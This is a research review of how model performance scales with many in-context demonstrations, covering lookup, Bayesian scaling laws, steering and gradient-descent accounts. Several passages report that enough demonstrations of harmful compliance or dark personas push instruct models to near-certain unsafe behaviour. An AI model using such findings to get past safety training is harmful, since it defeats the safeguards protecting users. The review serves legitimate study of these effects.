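Prompted models stop getting better at following instructions after a few dozen demonstrations, but on some tasks their accuracy keeps rising through hundreds or thousands. Much of the early evidence dates from 2024, when Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro could take a million tokens in one prompt. In *Many-Shot In-Context Learning*, Agarwal, Singh and colleagues used these long prompts to test how well the model translated English into Bemba and Kurdish, which language models handled poorly, and also fine-tuned it on the same data. The scores, out of 100, measure overlap with a human translation.

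| Language and method | 1 example | 250 examples | 997 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bemba, prompting | 28.3 | 43.3 | 47.2 |
| Bemba, fine-tuning | – | 43.8 | 47.7 |
| Kurdish, prompting | 39.5 | 42.7 | 44.0 |
| Kurdish, fine-tuning | – | 43.8 | 46.5 |

Fine-tuning's lead stayed at half a point on Bemba but grew from 1.1 to 2.5 points on Kurdish, a milder version of the widening gap seen in instruction following.

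With more examples, the model's success rate at planning deliveries by truck and plane also rose steadily, from 42% to 62%. An older version of the same model had stopped improving at about 10 examples. On financial news with flipped labels, accuracy started far below its usual level and came close to it with about 2,000 examples. Performance on other tasks peaked much sooner. Summaries of news articles from the XSum collection got worse after 50 examples, and accuracy on competition mathematics fell after about 125. In mathematics, listing problems without their solutions worked at least as well as including them, so the model was probably not learning how to solve problems from the examples.

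### Looking up similar examples

Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models*, investigated where such gains come from. They used five datasets that require the model to sort short texts into 6 to 151 categories. A version of Llama-2-7B with an 80,000-token window gained 36.8 points on average between 10 and 1,000 examples, and on some datasets it was still improving past 2,000. One dataset, Banking-77, consists of customers' messages to a bank, with 77 labels such as "lost or stolen card".

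The model might combine all the examples into a better rule for telling the categories apart, or a longer prompt might be more likely to contain a similar message whose label the model can copy. To separate these possibilities, the researchers used a search program to pick the examples that shared the most words with each new message. If the model mostly looks up similar examples, this selection should help a lot in a short prompt and very little in a long one, which will probably contain a good match anyway. On Banking-77, the advantage over random examples was 51.5 points with one example and 4.9 points with 1,500. The original Llama-2, with a window of only 4,000 tokens, reached 93.2% with selected examples, while the long-window version never got above 88.1% with random ones.

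A second test restricted attention between examples, which normally lets each example's tokens draw on every earlier example. The researchers divided the examples into blocks and let each example attend only to its own block, the two blocks before it and the first block in the prompt. The new message could still attend to every example. With blocks of 50 examples, the model kept 95% of its normal accuracy on Banking-77. Blocks of fewer than 10 brought accuracy close to zero, so the model needs to read each example alongside a few others. When the blocks were larger, adding more blocks raised accuracy sharply. The number of examples available to the new message seems to matter more than how thoroughly the model relates them to one another. The model could still be inferring a general rule, because information can pass from block to block through successive layers, and the new message can combine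 what it reads from many examples.

Zou, Khalifa and Wang (2024), in *On Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Long-Context Evaluation*, measured reliance on close matches across more kinds of task. They removed either the most similar or the least similar tenth of the examples and compared the results:

ratio = score without the least similar tenth / score without the most similar tenth

A ratio well above 1 means that losing the close matches did more damage. The ratio was high for sorting tasks and close to 1 for mathematics and summarisation. Sorting tasks still had the higher ratios when the researchers replaced the similar examples with dissimilar ones bearing the same labels, so missing labels did not explain all of the loss. Bertsch and colleagues likewise found that selecting similar examples did little to improve summaries of conversations and sometimes made them worse.

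Looking up similar examples can't explain every case in which accuracy keeps rising. When Agarwal and colleagues had Gemini classify lists of numbers, its accuracy roughly matched that of a program that takes a vote among the five nearest examples. But Gemini also learned to track whether the number of 1s so far in a 20-digit sequence was odd or even, and it kept improving up to 8,192 examples. The nearest examples are a poor guide on this task, because changing one early digit reverses every later label.

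### Why lookup does less for a manner of answering

A random prompt takes a long time to cover 77 labels. If the labels are equally common, the chance that a given label is missing after n examples is (76/77)^n:

| Random examples | Share of labels with no example |
|---|---|
| 10 | 88% |
| 30 | 68% |
| 100 | 27% |
| 300 | 2% |

Even after every label has appeared, further examples can still help by supplying closer matches to the new request. By contrast, every demonstration, including the first, shows a polite, well-organised way of answering, whether or not it resembles the request. *Unveiling In-Context Learning* (2024) similarly reports that giving the model the most similar examples available did not make it better at recognising which task a prompt sets.

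A bank message about a stolen card may need exactly the label given to an earlier message about a stolen card, which the model can look up in the demonstrations. It usually can't look up the content of an open-ended reply, because the demonstrations are about other subjects.

If this is right, accuracy should also flatten early on tasks that leave little to copy. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) describes such a task. The model reads a random walk through a network and predicts which node lies two steps to the right. The example networks have the same shape as the new one but different nodes in each position, so the model can't reuse an earlier answer. Accuracy improved in every model tested, but the gains tapered off by 32 examples.

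Stronger models may also need fewer similar examples, since a model that can work out the right category from its name has less use for them. Bertsch and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B on the dataset with 151 categories, and accuracy levelled off quite early. Part of the gain came from learning which labels were allowed, since the models produced fewer and fewer invalid ones.

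### Whether a model can use the extra examples

Later examples can contain useful information that a model fails to use. *MachineLearningLM* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with tabular data from fields such as finance and biology. Each example was a row of values with a label, and the researchers removed the column names so that the models couldn't rely on general knowledge. The paper's own model, also called MachineLearningLM, is Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct trained further on about three million artificial tasks of the same form. The table gives average accuracy in per cent, with a simple nearest-neighbour program for comparison.

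| Examples | Nearest neighbours | Qwen-2.5-7B | MachineLearningLM | GPT-5 mini | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 55.3 | 51.8 | 58.4 | 57.8 | 57.0 |
| 64 | 65.9 | 57.2 | 70.0 | 60.4 | 59.6 |
| 128 | 68.1 | 58.6 | 72.0 | 61.0 | 58.4 |
| 512 | 71.1 | 60.1 | 75.3 | 62.5 | 58.8 |

MachineLearningLM gained 16.9 points between 8 and 512 examples. OpenAI's o3-mini gained 1.8 points and did slightly worse with 512 examples than with 64. The nearest-neighbour program gained 15.8 points, so the extra examples were informative and o3-mini made almost no use of them. MachineLearningLM combines its answers over five orderings of the examples, which may account for some of its lead. Even so, the comparison with the original Qwen suggests that a plateau can come from how a model was trained and that training on other tasks can remove it.

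### Structured and open-ended tasks

A March 2026 study seems at first to draw the line between accuracy and behaviour quite sharply. Upasani, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Adaptation via Many-Shot Prompting*, found large gains on structured tasks and small ones on what they call open-ended generation. These are some of their results for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct:

| Task | No examples | 4 | 16 | 32 |
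|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting information (FDA) | 39.7 | 86.8 | 89.4 | 89.7 |
| Extracting information (SWDE) | 74.2 | 92.9 | 95.1 | 96.4 |
| Multiple-choice science (ARC-Challenge) | 38.8 | 93.7 | 93.5 | 93.5 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 87.6 | 94.7 | 94.8 | 94.8 |
| English to German | 34.5 | 37.0 | 37.4 | 37.5 |

Translation is the only open-ended task in the study, so the result provides little evidence about conversation. The structured tasks gained more than translation did, but they also got most of their improvement from the first four examples, and most of them leveled off just as early.

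The same researchers report that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct plateaus on Banking-77 at 50 to 70 examples per label, or 3,850 to 5,390 examples in total. The larger number fills the context window, so they could not test whether accuracy would have risen further. In one set of runs, accuracy was 80.8% at 50 per label and 82.3% at 70. Their best result came from only 77 examples chosen for their similarity to the new message, as we would expect if the model works by lookup.

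How long translation keeps improving with more examples seems to depend on how well the model already knows the language. Gemini gained far more on Bemba than Llama did on German. But Zou and colleagues found no clear trend for translation across their models. *Beyond Many-Shot Translation* (Salim, Carlin and colleagues, 2026) found that gains on Javanese and Sundanese levelled off at around 16,000 to 65,000 tokens of examples, in models that accept a million. It also points out that earlier studies usually took their examples and test sentences from the same source, which may have made long prompts look more useful than they are in practice.

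In *Selecting Demonstrations for Many-Shot In-Context Learning via Gradient Matching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) found that performance on open-ended tasks tended to improve steadily up to 128 random examples, which appears to contradict the idea that these tasks plateau early. They then gave Qwen2.5-72B 1,024 examples on four datasets. On the two they class as open-ended, accuracy rose from 36.7% to 42.1% (Break) and from 38.2% to 52.7% (SMCalFlow), but it fell on the two multiple-choice tasks. They suggest that longer answers give the model more to learn from.

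However, these open-ended tasks are very different from chat. In SMCalFlow, the model must turn a calendar request into a nested program, using commands such as "FindEventWrapperWithDefaults", and its answer must match the reference exactly. Each new example may introduce a command or a way of combining commands that the model couldn't have guessed. In that respect the task resembles Banking-77, but with much more to cover.

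### When the examples are worked solutions

Worked solutions to reasoning problems have different effects from labelled messages. Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, put up to 128 worked solutions in a prompt. Models trained to reason at length before answering generally improved as examples were added. Qwen3-14B, for instance, rose from 66.2% on geometry with 16 examples to 73.1% with 128. Ordinary instruct models had unstable results and often got worse with more examples.

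Selecting similar questions helped on Banking-77 but lowered accuracy on geometry, number theory and questions about detective stories. Problems that look alike can need different methods. For one question about a right-angled triangle, the most similar example relied on the fixed side ratios of a triangle with a 60° angle, which didn't help with the new problem. The models used the methods they were shown. When the researchers kept the questions and answers but replaced every worked solution with the first example's solution, Qwen3-14B's accuracy with 128 examples fell from 73.1% to 70.6%. With 16 examples, the change made almost no difference.

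The order of the examples also matters. On sorting tasks, Bertsch and colleagues found that shuffling changed fewer than half as many answers with 1,000 examples as with 10. But on reasoning tasks, Chung and colleagues found that accuracy varied more between orderings as they added examples. They also arranged the solutions so that each led smoothly to the next. With the same geometry examples, GPT-5.2's accuracy stayed near 76% from 16 to 128 examples in the original order, but fell from 81.2% to 76.0% in the smoother order.

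### How far the distinction holds

A score should keep rising as long as the next example is likely to contain something that the new request needs and the model can use. Whether the score measures behaviour or accuracy is a rougher guide, since accuracy on school mathematics flattens after four examples while accuracy on Banking-77 can keep rising for thousands. Some behaviours should therefore improve slowly too. A company's house style might include a hundred separate rules about dates, spelling and product names, and a prompt would need many demonstrations to cover them. Measuring how well a model follows such a style, rule by rule, would test this directly.

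Lookup also doesn't explain the gains from fine-tuning. If SkillMix demonstrations after the thirtieth contained nothing new, training on thousands of them shouldn't help either, apart from any gain from the extra passes over the data.

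## Demonstrations as evidence about which behaviour is wanted

A base model has learned from text by many kinds of writer, so at the start of a prompt it spreads its predictions over many ways the text could continue. Demonstrations are evidence about which kind of text this is. Once one kind is almost certain, perhaps after twenty demonstrations, a fiftieth can hardly change the reply.

This Bayesian account has three premises. Pretraining leaves the model with latent concepts, which are patterns of behaviour such as a persona or a way of answering, and each has a prior probability. Demonstrations then change these probabilities by Bayes' rule, so a concept gains in proportion to how well it predicted the demonstrations. Finally, the model's behaviour is a mixture in which each concept counts according to its current, or posterior, probability:

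p(answer | demonstrations) = sum over concepts of p(answer | concept) × p(concept | demonstrations)

"Belief" in a concept means this posterior probability and nothing more.

### The curve that follows from the premises

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, derived the learning curve that these premises imply. In the simplest case there are two concepts, the wanted behaviour with prior ρ+ and an alternative with prior ρ−. The wanted concept gives the demonstrated answer a probability of P+, and the alternative gives it a lower probability, P−. The derivation treats all demonstrations as identical. After n of them, the two concepts have weights of ρ+(P+)^n and ρ−(P−)^n, and averaging their predictions by weight gives the probability of the behaviour:

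p(n) = [ρ+(P+)^(n+1) + ρ−(P−)^(n+1)] / [ρ+(P+)^n + ρ−(P−)^n]

Dividing the numerator and denominator by (P+)^n leaves terms in (P−/P+)^n, which shrink to zero as n grows. The curve therefore approaches P+, the probability of the behaviour under the best-fitting concept. The priors affect only how quickly it gets there.

If P+ is 0.9 and P− is 0.3, each demonstration triples the odds of the wanted concept. A prior of 0.1 means odds of 1 to 9, so two demonstrations make the odds even. A prior of 0.001 means odds of 1 to 999, so reaching even odds takes log 999 / log 3, or about 6.3, demonstrations.

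| Demonstrations | Belief, prior 0.1 | Behaviour, prior 0.1 | Belief, prior 0.001 | Behaviour, prior 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.36 | 0.001 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.009 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.08 | 0.35 |
| 6 | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.42 | 0.55 |
| 8 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| 12 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.90 |

A prior one hundred times smaller requires about four more demonstrations to reach the same rate of the behaviour. Both curves level off at 0.9 rather than 1 because the concept produces the behaviour only nine times in ten, even when the model assigns the concept a probability close to 1.

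Real demonstrations provide less evidence than these invented ones, so Arora and colleagues multiply n by an efficiency, K, which they estimate from the data. If K were 0.1, the example with the smaller prior would need 63 demonstrations to reach even odds. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they estimated K at 0.067 for Machiavellianism, 0.064 for psychopathy and 0.026 for narcissism. The last value fits the persona curves of Bigelow and colleagues, in which narcissism took the most demonstrations.

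Because a judge's score isn't a probability, applying the law to instruction following also requires assuming that replies under each concept earn a typical score. The average score would then move from one concept's typical score towards the other's as the model's belief shifts, and then level off. A prompted base model would plateau at the typical score of whichever of its concepts best matches the demonstrations.

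Several MT-Bench results fit this explanation. Evol-Instruct demonstrations gave lower scores than SkillMix at every size, as expected if they select a concept that produces worse replies. Six answers shifted to the wrong requests lowered Llama's score far more than three did, and six are stronger evidence that answers in this text are unrelated to the requests. The single-exchange demonstrations that harmed replies to follow-up requests would likewise be evidence that conversations in this text end after one answer.

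These explanations came after the results, though. The only measure of how well a base model's best concept would score is the plateau itself, and because P+ can take any value, the law can fit a plateau at any height. The shape of the curve is a better test, since the law only allows the behaviour to rise towards P+ or stay level. Something else must explain why Gemini's adoption of reckless financial advice faded after eight demonstrations.

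### Evidence that adds up more slowly

On the log-odds scale, the law makes belief a straight line. Every demonstration adds the same amount, K × log(P+/P−). Bigelow and colleagues replaced the straight line with one that bends, because earlier studies had found that a model's loss on each successive demonstration falls as a power law. If the nth demonstration contributes A/n^α, with α between 0 and 1, the first N together contribute roughly

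A/1^α + A/2^α + ... + A/N^α ≈ A × N^(1−α) / (1−α)

Writing γ for A/(1−α) and adding the effect of activation steering gives their model:

log-odds of the behaviour = a·m + b + γ·N^(1−α)

Here b is the log-odds before any demonstrations, m is the strength of the steering, and a converts that strength into log-odds. With no steering, b = −4, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, the evidence equals the square root of the number of demonstrations. Four demonstrations bring the log-odds to −2, a probability of 0.12. With 16 the probability is 0.5, at log-odds of zero, and with 64 it is 0.98. The first demonstration adds 1 to the log-odds, while the sixty-fifth adds only 0.06.

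Steering moves the whole curve. The behaviour reaches even odds at

N* = [−(a·m + b)/γ]^(1/(1−α))

which in this example is 16. Steering worth +2 would reduce it to 4, and steering worth −2 would raise it to 36. A push that looks modest in log-odds can therefore save or cost many demonstrations.

Prompts alone could not test the claim that the two influences add. Bigelow and colleagues combined 25 prompt lengths with 33 steering strengths and estimated the four constants for each persona. They then predicted the model's behaviour at steering strengths they had left out of the estimate. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the predictions correlated with the measurements at 0.98, and the predicted values of N* correlated with the observed ones at 0.97. Correlations across the full range of prompts and strengths were about as high for Qwen-2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-70B, but only 0.87 for traits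 the model already tended to show.

The additive pattern holds only for moderate steering. Under stronger steering, answers drifted towards an equal chance of "yes" and "no", even in long prompts. The strength at which this began differed between personas. Steering had no clear effect on some models, such as Phi-4-mini. The researchers suggest that such a model may not represent belief along a single direction, or that the method used to find that direction failed.

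The model's main limitation in explaining the plateau is that its prediction always approaches 1, because N^(1−α) eventually outgrows b, however negative b is. The formula can describe a persona that reaches its ceiling, but not an AlpacaEval win rate that stays near 15%. The high correlations are not evidence against a lower limit, because correlation ignores differences of scale. Predictions that ended at 1.0 would correlate perfectly with measurements that followed the same curve scaled down to end at 0.9.

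The obvious repair is to combine the two formulas, taking belief from this one and the end point from the law of Arora and colleagues:

probability of the behaviour = P− + (P+ − P−) × belief

The combined curve bends to fit the persona data and can level off at any value. It also has two more constants to estimate, and a curve that stays near 1 provides little information about them.

### When old examples fade

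Evidence could also stop accumulating because a model gives less weight to older examples. Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, studied this with coin flips because the right answer is easy to calculate. They gave models a list of flips and measured the probability each model assigned to heads on the next one. All the models began with a bias towards heads. Base models mostly ignored a sentence stating how often the coin lands on heads, but three example flips moved their predictions considerably. After a hundred flips, the predictions were still somewhat off the coin's true rate.

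To describe the updating, the researchers keep a running count of heads and a running count of tails. Before adding each new flip, they multiply both counts by a discount, d. With d = 1 this is ordinary Bayesian updating, and with d below 1 older flips fade. If each older example counts 0.95 as much as the one after it, the total weight of a prompt is

1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + ... = 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20

so no prompt, however long, is worth more than 20 fresh examples. The table compares this with full counting and with the square-root rule from the example above.

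| Examples in the prompt | Full weight | Square root | Discount of 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 3.2 | 8.0 |
| 30 | 30 | 5.5 | 15.7 |
| 100 | 100 | 10.0 | 19.9 |
| 300 | 300 | 17.3 | 20.0 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 31.6 | 20.0 |

The values in the square-root column never stop growing, but those in the discounted column have almost levelled off by 100 demonstrations, which would match the timing of the instruction-following plateau well.

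A limit on the evidence produces a plateau below the ceiling only if the prior keeps its full strength while the demonstrations fade. In the rule used by Gupta and colleagues, the model's starting bias fades along with the old flips, so a run of nothing but heads still takes the prediction close to 1. But it seems possible for a habit that training has built into the weights to keep its full strength. Suppose the starting log-odds are −4, a fresh demonstration adds 0.2, and fading limits the demonstrations' total contribution to 4. The log-odds can then rise no higher than zero, which is a probability of 0.5. With a starting value of −2, the same demonstrations would take the probability to 0.88. The height of the plateau would then depend on the prior, contrary to the law of Arora and colleagues.

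The steering experiments can help distinguish these possibilities, because steering acts like a change in the prior. If the persona curves levelled off because later demonstrations added less evidence, steering the model away from a persona should lower the level at which they plateau. Instead, it mostly delayed their rise, so any limit on the evidence must be too high to matter for these personas, though instruction following could still be different.

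The discount of 0.95 is illustrative. Gupta and colleagues estimated values from 0.31 for an instruct version of Gemma-2-2B to 0.91 for Mistral-7B-Instruct, which would give even the longest prompt the weight of only 1.4 to 11 examples. In the sequences they used, the coin changed halfway from 75% heads to 25%, so relying on recent flips was correct. Their estimate for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is 0.47, which would limit any prompt to the weight of fewer than two examples. But that model's persona curves keep rising over many more demonstrations than that, so the estimates don't carry over to prompts in which every example points the same way.

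### How close prompts come to the best possible learning

Even if a model updates well on its first few examples, small errors might matter more as the remaining uncertainty shrinks. Joo and Klabjan (2025), in *Technical Debt in In-Context Learning*, tested this by training small transformers from scratch to predict the next point on a wavy curve. Each prompt contained noisy points from a new curve built from up to ten frequencies. The best possible predictor for this task is known, and it averages the predictions for each possible number of frequencies, weighted by posterior probability.

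To reach low accuracies, which took up to about 19 examples, the transformer needed at most 1.1 times as many examples as the best predictor. This ratio, averaged over nine combinations of signal strength and noise, rose to about 1.2 at higher accuracies and about 1.45 at the highest. Simpler statistical methods, which choose one number of frequencies and ignore the rest, did worse than the transformer with few examples but better with many. When the accuracy target was demanding, the transformer missed it in about a fifth of cases, even with three times as many examples as the best competing method.

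Joo and Klabjan explain the growing ratio by splitting the transformer's error into two parts. The first is the uncertainty that even the best predictor has, which shrinks with every example. The second is the transformer's excess error, which stayed roughly constant. Suppose the first part is 1/√n after n examples and the second is 0.05. To reach an error of 0.2, the best predictor needs 25 examples and the transformer needs about 45. To reach 0.1, the best predictor needs 100 and the transformer needs 400. The best predictor reaches 0.05 with 400 examples, but the transformer can't reach it with any number because its excess error alone is 0.05.

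A constant excess would produce a true plateau, but the evidence for one is limited. The transformers were trained on prompts of up to 50 examples and tested on up to 100. Some inefficiency appeared within 50 examples, so unfamiliar prompt lengths can't be the whole cause, but most of the highest accuracies required longer prompts than those used in training. Total error was still falling at 100 examples. Larger models and longer training prompts reduced the excess but didn't change how it behaved as prompts grew. The paper also proves that inefficiency must increase with the accuracy required, but the proof assumes that the excess never vanishes.

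An inefficiency of 1.45 is also much too small to account for the instruction-following curve. It would mean that Llama needs 1.45 times as many demonstrations as an ideal learner, or about 44 instead of 30, but the measured curve stays flat from 30 to 250. An excess that no number of examples removes could keep the curve flat, but that would be a limit on what the model can produce once it has understood the demonstrations, much like a P+ below 1.

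### Whether the updating is really Bayesian

The Bayesian law's good fit to measured curves is weak evidence for the account, because other formulas fit about as well. Arora and colleagues tested their law on seven instruct models with 1 to 405 billion weights, using two reasoning tasks, three persona questionnaires and a set of harmful requests with compliant answers. They compared it with two kinds of power law and a logistic curve, none derived from Bayes' rule. The average error, as a fraction of the average probability, was 0.163 for the Bayesian law and between 0.160 and 0.168 for the other formulas. Most of the differences were within statistical noise.

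On the persona questionnaires, where the account should do best, a power law with a limit at both ends had a smaller error than the Bayesian law in 19 of the 21 combinations of model and persona. The margins were small, and the power law has roughly one more adjustable constant per behaviour. The Bayesian law was better at predicting the rest of a curve from its beginning, at least for small models trained on artificial sequences. When given the first 5% of each curve, it had an error of 0.049 on the remainder, compared with 0.062 to 0.114 for the others, but it had no advantage when given the first half.

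Other researchers have directly tested whether models update as a Bayesian learner would. Suppose a model is given 50 coin flips and assigns heads a probability of 0.3. If it then generates 25 more flips and adds them to its context, those flips carry no new information about the coin. Its prediction may change in any one run, but it should still average 0.3 over many runs. This is the martingale property, which a Bayesian learner must have whenever the order of the examples carries no information.

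Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, ran this test on Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and several GPT models up to GPT-4. When the models generated 25 flips themselves, most passed, and GPT-4 was the main exception. With 100 flips, failures were much more common. Tests with numbers drawn from a bell curve and with short descriptions of patients also produced failures, and the researchers concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian.

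They also measured how fast the models' uncertainty about the coin shrank as they read more flips. It shrank more slowly than Bayesian learning requires in Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5, while Mistral-7B and the largest GPT-3 model came closer to the Bayesian rate. This matters more for learning curves than the drift does, because it means later examples contribute less than they would under Bayesian learning. Like the bending line of Bigelow and colleagues, it implies that improvement is slow but does not stop.

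In a newer test, *From Drift to Coherence* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gave an instruct version of Llama-3.1-8B ordinary multiple-choice questions and asked it to answer each one repeatedly. The model's average prediction drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled, so the failures came early rather than late, as they had in the coin test. The researchers point out that a steady average is necessary for Bayesian updating but doesn't prove it. Putting five of the model's separately drawn answers in the prompt removed most of the early drift.

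The failures may matter little in practice. In *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) accept that language models change their predictions when someone shuffles a list of coin flips, which an exact Bayesian learner would not do. They measure how much worse the models' predictions are than the Bayesian ones. After 256 symbols from a random source, two Qwen2.5 models did worse than the Bayesian ideal by 0.011 to 0.039 bits per prediction, once the researchers had mixed in a small uniform component to avoid near-zero probabilities. This means the models gave the correct symbol about 1% to 3% less probability than the ideal. Early in a sequence, their predictions were also closer to the Bayesian ones than to a simple tally of past frequencies, which would give no probability to a symbol that hasn't appeared yet.

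These tests all use simple random sequences, not styles or ways of answering. On such sequences, models come close to Bayesian updating but depart from it measurably. Approximate updating is enough for the explanation of the plateau, which requires only that the model become nearly certain of one concept within a few dozen demonstrations. The explanation also assumes that a model can be certain of the concept and still behave in a mediocre way. That assumption is doubtful, and coin flips can't test it.

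### What training would have to change

A prompt moves probability between concepts without changing them. Arora and colleagues compared the base and instruct versions of Llama-3.1-8B and found that instruction training had lowered the prior of unsafe behaviour, but enough demonstrations still raised its probability close to 1. They concluded that training changes the prior but not the model's knowledge of each behaviour. This counts against the explanation that fine-tuning keeps helping after prompting stops because it also improves the concepts.

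The fine-tuned Llama overtook its best prompt and kept improving, which is hard to explain on this account. As in the worked example, changing the prior shifts a curve left or right without raising its end. If fine-tuning on SkillMix did nothing else, the trained model would start nearer to the prompt's plateau and stop improving once it got there.

The estimates are more mixed than the conclusion drawn from them. An appendix lists the efficiency K and each curve's endpoint, P+, for both versions of the model. Each persona has two ends because the researchers tested both the trait and its opposite.

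| Behaviour | K, base | K, instruct | End, base | End, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machiavellianism | 0.160 | 0.067 | 0.61–0.62 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Narcissism | 0.109 | 0.026 | 0.53–0.62 | 0.98–1.00 |
| Psychopathy | 0.155 | 0.064 | 0.61–0.63 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Judging everyday claims | 0.399 | 0.222 | 0.53 | 0.89 |
| Logical reasoning | 0.033 | 1.539 | 0.23 | 0.39 |
| Complying with harmful requests | 0.015 | 0.035 | 0.85 | 0.39 |

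The instruct version's curves end far higher than the base version's for every persona and lower for harmful requests, so instruction training appears to have changed more than the prior. If it had changed only the prior, the last two columns would match. But the base version's estimates of 0.53 to 0.63 may well be too low, because its probabilities declined in long prompts and the law cannot describe a decline, so the fitted curve settles on a low end. The figures for harmful requests are uncertain for another reason. Those answers are long, so fewer of them fit in a prompt, and the estimated ends may lie beyond anything the researchers measured.

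Their experiments with artificial sequences are cleaner. They trained small models on five random sources, then fine-tuned them on just one. With enough fine-tuning, the prior shifted abruptly to that source, though larger models needed more training before this happened. Fine-tuning also changed the probabilities within the sources. Training on pairs of preferred and rejected sequences changed these probabilities more, and lowered them for the source it was meant to favour.

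Zhao and colleagues' results suggest that instruction training also changed the level at which Mistral's curve ends. With URIAL in the prompt, the instruct version gave better first replies than the base version. If the two models differed only in their priors, they should give the same replies once the demonstrations have made clear which behaviour is wanted. URIAL's three demonstrations may be too few for that, so the gap isn't conclusive. But larger sets of SkillMix demonstrations slightly lowered the instruct version's score, as if the model already had a better way of answering and the demonstrations were drawing it away from that.

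Both findings may be right, but about different behaviours. Language models are pretrained on a lot of text by and about narcissists, and an instruct model that answers in character almost every time has little to gain from further training except how readily the persona appears. Writing a correct and complete answer to an unfamiliar request is harder. A base model's best concept of how to do this could fall well short of what the same network can learn to do, or could leave out part of the target behaviour.

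Researchers could distinguish the two kinds of change by fine-tuning a base model on 100, 1,000 and 4,000 SkillMix examples, then measuring each version's scores with 0 to 200 demonstrations in the prompt. If training had changed only the prior, all the versions would reach the same score given enough demonstrations. If it had improved the concept, versions trained on more examples would level off at higher scores.

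## In-context learning as implicit gradient descent

On the Bayesian account, a prompt selects a behaviour that the model already has. A rival hypothesis, implicit gradient descent, is that the model learns from demonstrations much as it would in training, except that its weights stay fixed and its layers compute something like gradient steps on its activations. This could explain the plateau. Training can run for as many steps as the compute budget allows, but a model has a fixed number of layers, so it can take only a fixed number of steps on a prompt, however many demonstrations the prompt contains.

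### How an attention layer can take a gradient step

The clearest case is linear regression. Each demonstration is a list of numbers x with a target y, and the learner looks for weights w that make w·x close to y. The loss over N demonstrations is

L(w) = (1/2N) × sum of (w·x_i − y_i)²

and its gradient is the average of (w·x_i − y_i)x_i. Starting from w = 0, one step of size η gives w = (η/N) × sum of y_i x_i. The prediction for a new input x* is then

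(η/N) × sum of y_i (x_i·x*)

*Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson et al., 2022) shows that one attention layer can compute exactly this if it leaves out the softmax. Such linear attention multiplies each value by its raw score and adds up the results. Suppose each demonstration is a single token holding both x_i and y_i. If the key matrix picks out x_i, the query matrix picks out x*, the value matrix picks out y_i and a final matrix multiplies by η/N, the layer's output is the prediction above. The layer also updates the demonstrations by subtracting from each y_i the amount the step adds to its prediction. The next layer takes its step on the remainders, so K layers can take K steps.

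For example, suppose the rule is y = 2x, the demonstrations are (1, 2) and (−1, −2), the new input is 3 and the step size is 0.3. The first layer predicts 0.15 × (2×3 + 2×3) = 1.8, when the right answer is 6. It also reduces the two targets to 1.4 and −1.4. The second layer adds 0.15 × (1.4×3 + 1.4×3) = 1.26, which brings the prediction to 3.06.

The construction shows only that suitable weights exist, so von Oswald and colleagues also trained small transformers on regression problems. A single trained layer made almost the same predictions as one gradient step with the best step size, and its weights matched the construction after rescaling. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) proves that one layer of linear attention can do no better than one such step on such data.

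### Why extra examples might stop helping

In the example above, two layers left 49% of the error in w. If the inputs have a variance of one in every direction, an exact gradient step of size 0.3 leaves 70% of the error, so K steps leave 0.7^K of it, which is 49% after two steps and 3% after ten. More demonstrations of the same kind would not have changed the 49%, because they bring the estimated gradient closer to the exact one but add no steps.

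With a limited number of examples, the estimate is also noisy. For normally distributed inputs of d numbers each and targets without noise, the average squared error in w after one step, as a share of the original, is

(1 − η)² + η²(d + 1)/N

The first term comes from stopping after one gradient step. The second comes from noise in the gradient and shrinks as examples are added. The table gives the root-mean-square error for 20-dimensional inputs.

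| Examples | One step of size 0.3 | Two steps of size 0.3 | One step of the best size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82% | 78% | 82% |
| 30 | 74% | 63% | 64% |
| 100 | 71% | 54% | 42% |
| 300 | 70% | 51% | 26% |
| 1,000 | 70% | 50% | 14% |
| No limit | 70% | 49% | 0% |

The columns for steps of size 0.3 look a lot like the instruction-following curve, with early gains and then a plateau far from perfect. How soon they flatten depends on d. With inputs of two numbers, one step leaves 72% after ten examples, close to its limit of 70%. A style that varies in only a few ways should therefore plateau sooner than a complicated task.

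The argument would also explain why performance plateaued sooner with carefully chosen demonstrations. One well-chosen demonstration can provide about as good a gradient as thirty random ones, but the number of steps stays the same. Fine-tuning has no such limit on steps, and Zhao and colleagues' largest training runs took about 470.

### Trained layers can take better steps

The last column of the table has no floor, even though it also uses only one step. With unit variance, one exact step of size 1 removes the whole error. The 49% in the example therefore comes from the small step size as much as from the lack of layers.

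Bordelon, Letey and Pehlevan (2025), in *Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression*, worked out when depth matters for transformers with linear attention. If the inputs vary in the same way in every prompt, training can build a correction into the weights, called preconditioning, that rescales the gradient so that the error shrinks equally fast in every direction. Given enough examples in the prompt, one layer is then enough to remove all the error, so further layers bring no benefit.

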